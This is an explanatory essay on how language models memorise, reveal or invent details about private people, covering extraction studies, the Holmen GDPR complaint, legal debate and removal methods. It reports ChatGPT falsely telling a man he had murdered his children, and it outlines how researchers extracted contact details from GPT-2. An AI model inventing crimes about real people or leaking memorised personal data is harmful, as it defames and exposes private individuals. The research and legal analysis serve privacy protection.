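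Asking a model to recite a source about a private person can lead it to reveal memorised personal information or invent details. RECITE prompts the model for a Wikipedia paragraph, but most people have no Wikipedia page. The prompt doesn't suggest replying that the page doesn't exist, and the model can fill the gap with text it memorised elsewhere, such as a list of contacts, or with whatever usually appears in a biography.

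Reciting 20 passages also gives a model 20 chances to reveal personal information. If it writes a person's real address in 5% of its recitations, the chance that the address appears at least once in 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The vote would almost never select the address, but any log of the passages would still include it.

### Contact details from GPT-2

The best-known early evidence of personal details in a model's weights comes from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021). The researchers generated 600,000 pieces of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, without prompting it about anyone in particular. They looked for signs of memorisation, such as text to which GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability than a smaller model did. They picked 1,800 candidates, searched for them on the web and confirmed the matches with OpenAI, which had the training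 data.

Of the 1,800 outputs, 604 contained memorised text. Of these, 46 named individuals outside news stories, and 32 contained contact information, half of it belonging to private individuals. One output gave a person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and postal address. According to the abstract, such details could come from a single training document. Removing duplicate documents would therefore not have been enough to protect these people.

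These counts don't show how often GPT-2 revealed personal details, because the researchers checked only the most suspicious outputs. GPT-2 is also long obsolete, and its developers had not trained it to refuse requests.

### What newer models write about private people

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) had 303 EU residents test OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on themselves. Each participant entered their full name, chose three of 50 kinds of personal detail and gave the true values. The software then prompted GPT-4o to complete sentences such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho". Some sentences ended with the first two characters of the true value and others with random characters.

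| Detail | Participants who chose it | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% |

Overall, participants judged 45% of GPT-4o's top answers correct. It did well on details that are easy to guess and badly on those that require a record of the person. For example, seven of the eight participants who checked how many people they had killed judged the answer correct, presumably because it was zero.

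Even the high scores may be inflated, because the software gave GPT-4o a hint. For a participant with blue eyes, it supplied "bl", which strongly suggests blue. The random letter pairs always contained a vowel, so none was "br" for brown. Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o wasn't just guessing the most common trait, since it often got blue eyes right, but the hint could also explain those correct answers. They adjusted for what the model writes about an unnamed person, which should remove some of the hint's effect. The low scores are more informative because GPT-4o failed despite the hint, though the software often cut dates and longer answers short.

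A person's name can also be a clue. Accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% for those who didn't. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, 2026) point out that the output alone can't show whether a model memorised a record, inferred the detail from clues or relied on what is common in the population. Memorisation is much easier to establish for public figures. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave their birth dates with a precision of at least 83%, while a random guess would be right less than once in 35,000 tries.

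Email addresses and phone numbers are harder to guess than eye colour, but a prompt can still give them away. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three multilingual models with up to 13 billion weights, whose training data is public. Given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. For a prompt p and a target s, they measured how much the prompt reveals by

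overlap = (length of the longest string that s and p share) / (length of s)

If the prompt contains the fax number 555-0143 and the target is the phone number 555-0142, the two numbers share six of seven digits, an overlap of 0.86. Nearly all the successes had a high overlap. When Luo and colleagues kept only the cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. Prompts built around a person's name recovered only 0.06% of email addresses.

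Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated the privacy risk. That seems right for studies that supply a name and then count a guessable address as memorised. Guessing hardly explains the GPT-2 results, where the prompts didn't name the people. The three models are also small and old, and larger models usually memorise more. For the person concerned, it may not matter much whether the model memorised the correct email address or guessed it.

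Good figures on false statements about private people are harder to find. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking three popular models for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation. None gave the correct title or year. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open Swiss model, describes more targeted tests. In one, the model almost always rejected an invented lawsuit, except in a language with little training data. It mostly refused to write about private people, though the results varied a lot between names and languages. Refusal training may therefore protect people better in some languages than in others.

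### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, the city in the story, according to the complaint that noyb (2025), an Austrian digital rights organisation, filed for him in Norway on 20 March 2025. The age gap between the two boys in the story was also close to the real one.

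The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* points out that it is unclear how ChatGPT got these details right. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so a model could guess it from a Norwegian name, but it would be less likely to guess three sons correctly. The murder story might come from the kind of text the model was imitating, because people who are not politicians, athletes or artists often get into the national news through a crime or an accident. This is speculation, and the model might also have mixed in facts about somebody else.

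The complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which also applies in Norway. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data during the investigation, and to consider a fine.

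OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT without online search, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb agrees that search stopped the false story but objects that the incorrect data may still be in the model. That may be true, but ChatGPT could instead have made the story up from general patterns, in which case there was no stored story to delete. Running the old model many times without search would help to tell which happened, since a story that kept coming back would suggest that the weights strongly favour it.

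The Irish data protection authority has since taken over the case. noyb still lists it as pending, a year and eight months after filing.

Lawyers also disagree about whether an invented statement counts as personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Recitation is especially risky by that test, because the prompt asks for text that looks like a factual source.

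### Does a model contain personal data?

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). It argues that merely storing a language model does not count as processing personal data, because "no personal data is stored in LLMs", as poklaszlo (2024) reports in *Do large language models store personal data?* In this view, people have rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model. Even unlawful training would not automatically make it unlawful to use the model, according to the summary by datenrecht.ch.

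The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. The EDPB (2024) holds that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting data about the people in its training data and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

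GPT-2 would probably fail these tests, since researchers extracted private contact details from it. A model that revealed nothing beyond guessable addresses might pass. Asking a model to recite a source is certainly a method people are likely to use, so a developer who tested a model only with ordinary questions would have weak evidence that it is anonymous.

A model could also pass both tests and still invent a murder conviction, because no such conviction was in its training data. Holmen's complaint is mainly about the accuracy of an output, so it could succeed even under the Hamburg view. IAPP's *Do LLMs store personal data?* argues that storage is the wrong question. The EU's Court of Justice held search engine operators responsible because showing results for a person's name can seriously affect that person, without asking what the engine stored. The analogy is useful for deciding who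 is responsible, but a model has no equivalent of the link that a search engine can remove.

*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* argues, contrary to Hamburg, that the GDPR still applies after training to a model that has memorised personal data. Germany's federal data protection authority ran a consultation on the issue until August 2025 (BfDI, *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, 2025). The Munich court's finding that song lyrics were reproducible from GPT-4's weights also makes Hamburg's premise harder to defend, although that was a copyright case. The data-protection question still seems open.

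Much depends on the answer for anyone who wants to use their rights. The positions imply roughly the following:

| Right | If only inputs and outputs count | If the model counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Hand over stored chats and outputs about the person | Also find out what the weights associate with the person |
| Correction | Correct stored records and stop repeating the error | Also change the weights so that they favour the true fact |
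| Erasure | Delete stored text and block future outputs | Also remove the information from the weights, or retrain |

Access to the model would be the hardest to provide, and the other rights partly depend on it. Staufer (2025) argues in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that a developer must determine which facts about a person a model has memorised before any removal method makes sense. Staufer and Morehouse's tool sends at least 105 requests for each kind of detail, so checking all 50 kinds would take at least 5,250 requests per person. The results would still mix memorised facts with guesses, and could reveal one person's details to someone else with the same name.

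### Removing a person from a model

The remedies differ mainly in whether they remove information, make it harder to reach or only hide it:

| Remedy | Real address | Invented crime | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a page from a search index | Search can't find it, but the model may recite it | No effect unless the page contains the story | Very low |
| Cleaning the training data | Makes recitation less likely | Little effect | A new training run |
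| Unlearning | Makes recitation less likely, without a guarantee | No document to unlearn | Possible damage to other knowledge |
| Output filter | Hidden if the filter recognises it | Hidden if the filter recognises it | Blocks accurate information too |
| Facts kept outside the weights | Deleted along with every entry that contains it | Uncertain | Special training and much less to recite |

Search helped Holmen because ChatGPT could use the results instead of inventing an answer. But for someone with no web presence, a search may return only pages about other people with the same name.

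Removing duplicates before training reduces verbatim copying, as the extraction experiments showed, but a model can still reproduce a detail that appeared in only one document. Developers can also remove personal details directly. Software can recognise the pattern of a phone number, but Magnussen and Böhme point out that it can't tell whether the number belongs to a person or a business.

A related method, Goldfish Loss, changes the training calculation instead of the text. It skips some tokens in each document, so the model is never trained to predict the complete sequence. *Apertus* (2025) reports that this kept verbatim recall low in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, though recall rose slightly in the largest model for the most repeated texts. The method targets exact wording, so a model could presumably still learn an address from several pages that word it differently.

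Unlearning tries to remove information from a finished model. In a common version, further training minimises

L = L_keep − λ × L_forget

L_keep is the model's error on text it should still predict well, and L_forget is its error on the text to remove. Because L_forget is subtracted, training increases it, and λ controls how strongly. The information remains if λ is too low, but if λ is too high, the model loses related knowledge or even starts writing badly.

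It is also difficult to show that unlearning worked. Staufer and Morehouse write that the methods are still hard to scale, hard to guarantee, and vulnerable to people who teach the model the information again or get around its safeguards. A single test question will probably miss an address that the model writes only once in 1,000 attempts. In Bernklau's case, unlearning accurate court reports would remove useful text and might not stop the model from confusing a reporter with a defendant.

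Output filters are faster. Microsoft's filter blocked Bernklau's name completely, which stopped the accusations but could also make his journalism harder to find. According to noyb, OpenAI argued in an earlier case about a wrong date of birth that it could block the information for certain prompts but not correct it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested a more selective filter on AI agents with stored memories of earlier sessions. A second model was given rules about which kinds of information each recipient was allowed to see, and it deleted the rest. This suppressed the disclosures but led to more refusals on the agents' tasks. A chatbot answering strangers would rarely have such clear rules about what each reader may see.

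The most thorough approach is to stop the model from learning the facts in the first place. Limited Memory Language Models store facts in an external database as short statements of a subject, a relation and an object. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, extended the idea to ordinary text:

1. Software marks the facts in the training text and writes a question for each one.
2. The model learns to predict the rest of the text and to signal when it needs a fact, but it gets no training on predicting the facts themselves.
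3. When the trained model gives the signal, software uses its internal state to search the database, inserts the closest fact and lets the model continue.

If M is the set of positions occupied by facts, the part of the training that covers prediction minimises

−Σ_{t ∉ M} log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

A second part teaches the model to match each gap with the right question. Every database entry also points to its source document, which a recitation can't do reliably.

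The approach works surprisingly well for small models. A version with 360 million weights scored about as well as GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA-Verified, and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used a large external database, so this doesn't compare memories of equal size. The database built from Wikipedia alone has about 240 million entries, and the one that adds general web text has about 2.2 billion.

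Deleting an entry takes effect immediately and requires no retraining. But the same address may be in several entries, and facts that the software failed to mark can still end up in the weights. After a deletion, the search could also return the closest remaining entry, which might describe someone with a similar name. Unless the system rejects poor matches, it could then attribute that person's details to the person whose entry was deleted.

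Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names in the training text with placeholders. Their models answered closed-book questions at close to chance, but were better at using supplied text. Given passages from a search, their 1.7-billion-weight model scored 63.4% on TriviaQA, compared with 52.8% for a model trained on the same text with its names intact. Their model also declined to answer 17% of the time, compared with 10% for the other.

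The software missed 10–13% of the names and was more likely to miss rare ones. Cohen and colleagues consider this acceptable because rare names account for little of a model's knowledge. The misses matter more for privacy, because private people's names are rare in the training data.

A model trained this way has almost nothing to recite about any named person or place. Removing only private people from the training data would weaken recitation much less, because memory is least reliable for obscure subjects anyway. Developers would then need to decide who counts as private, which is difficult when a court reporter, a defendant and an unrelated person can all have the same name.
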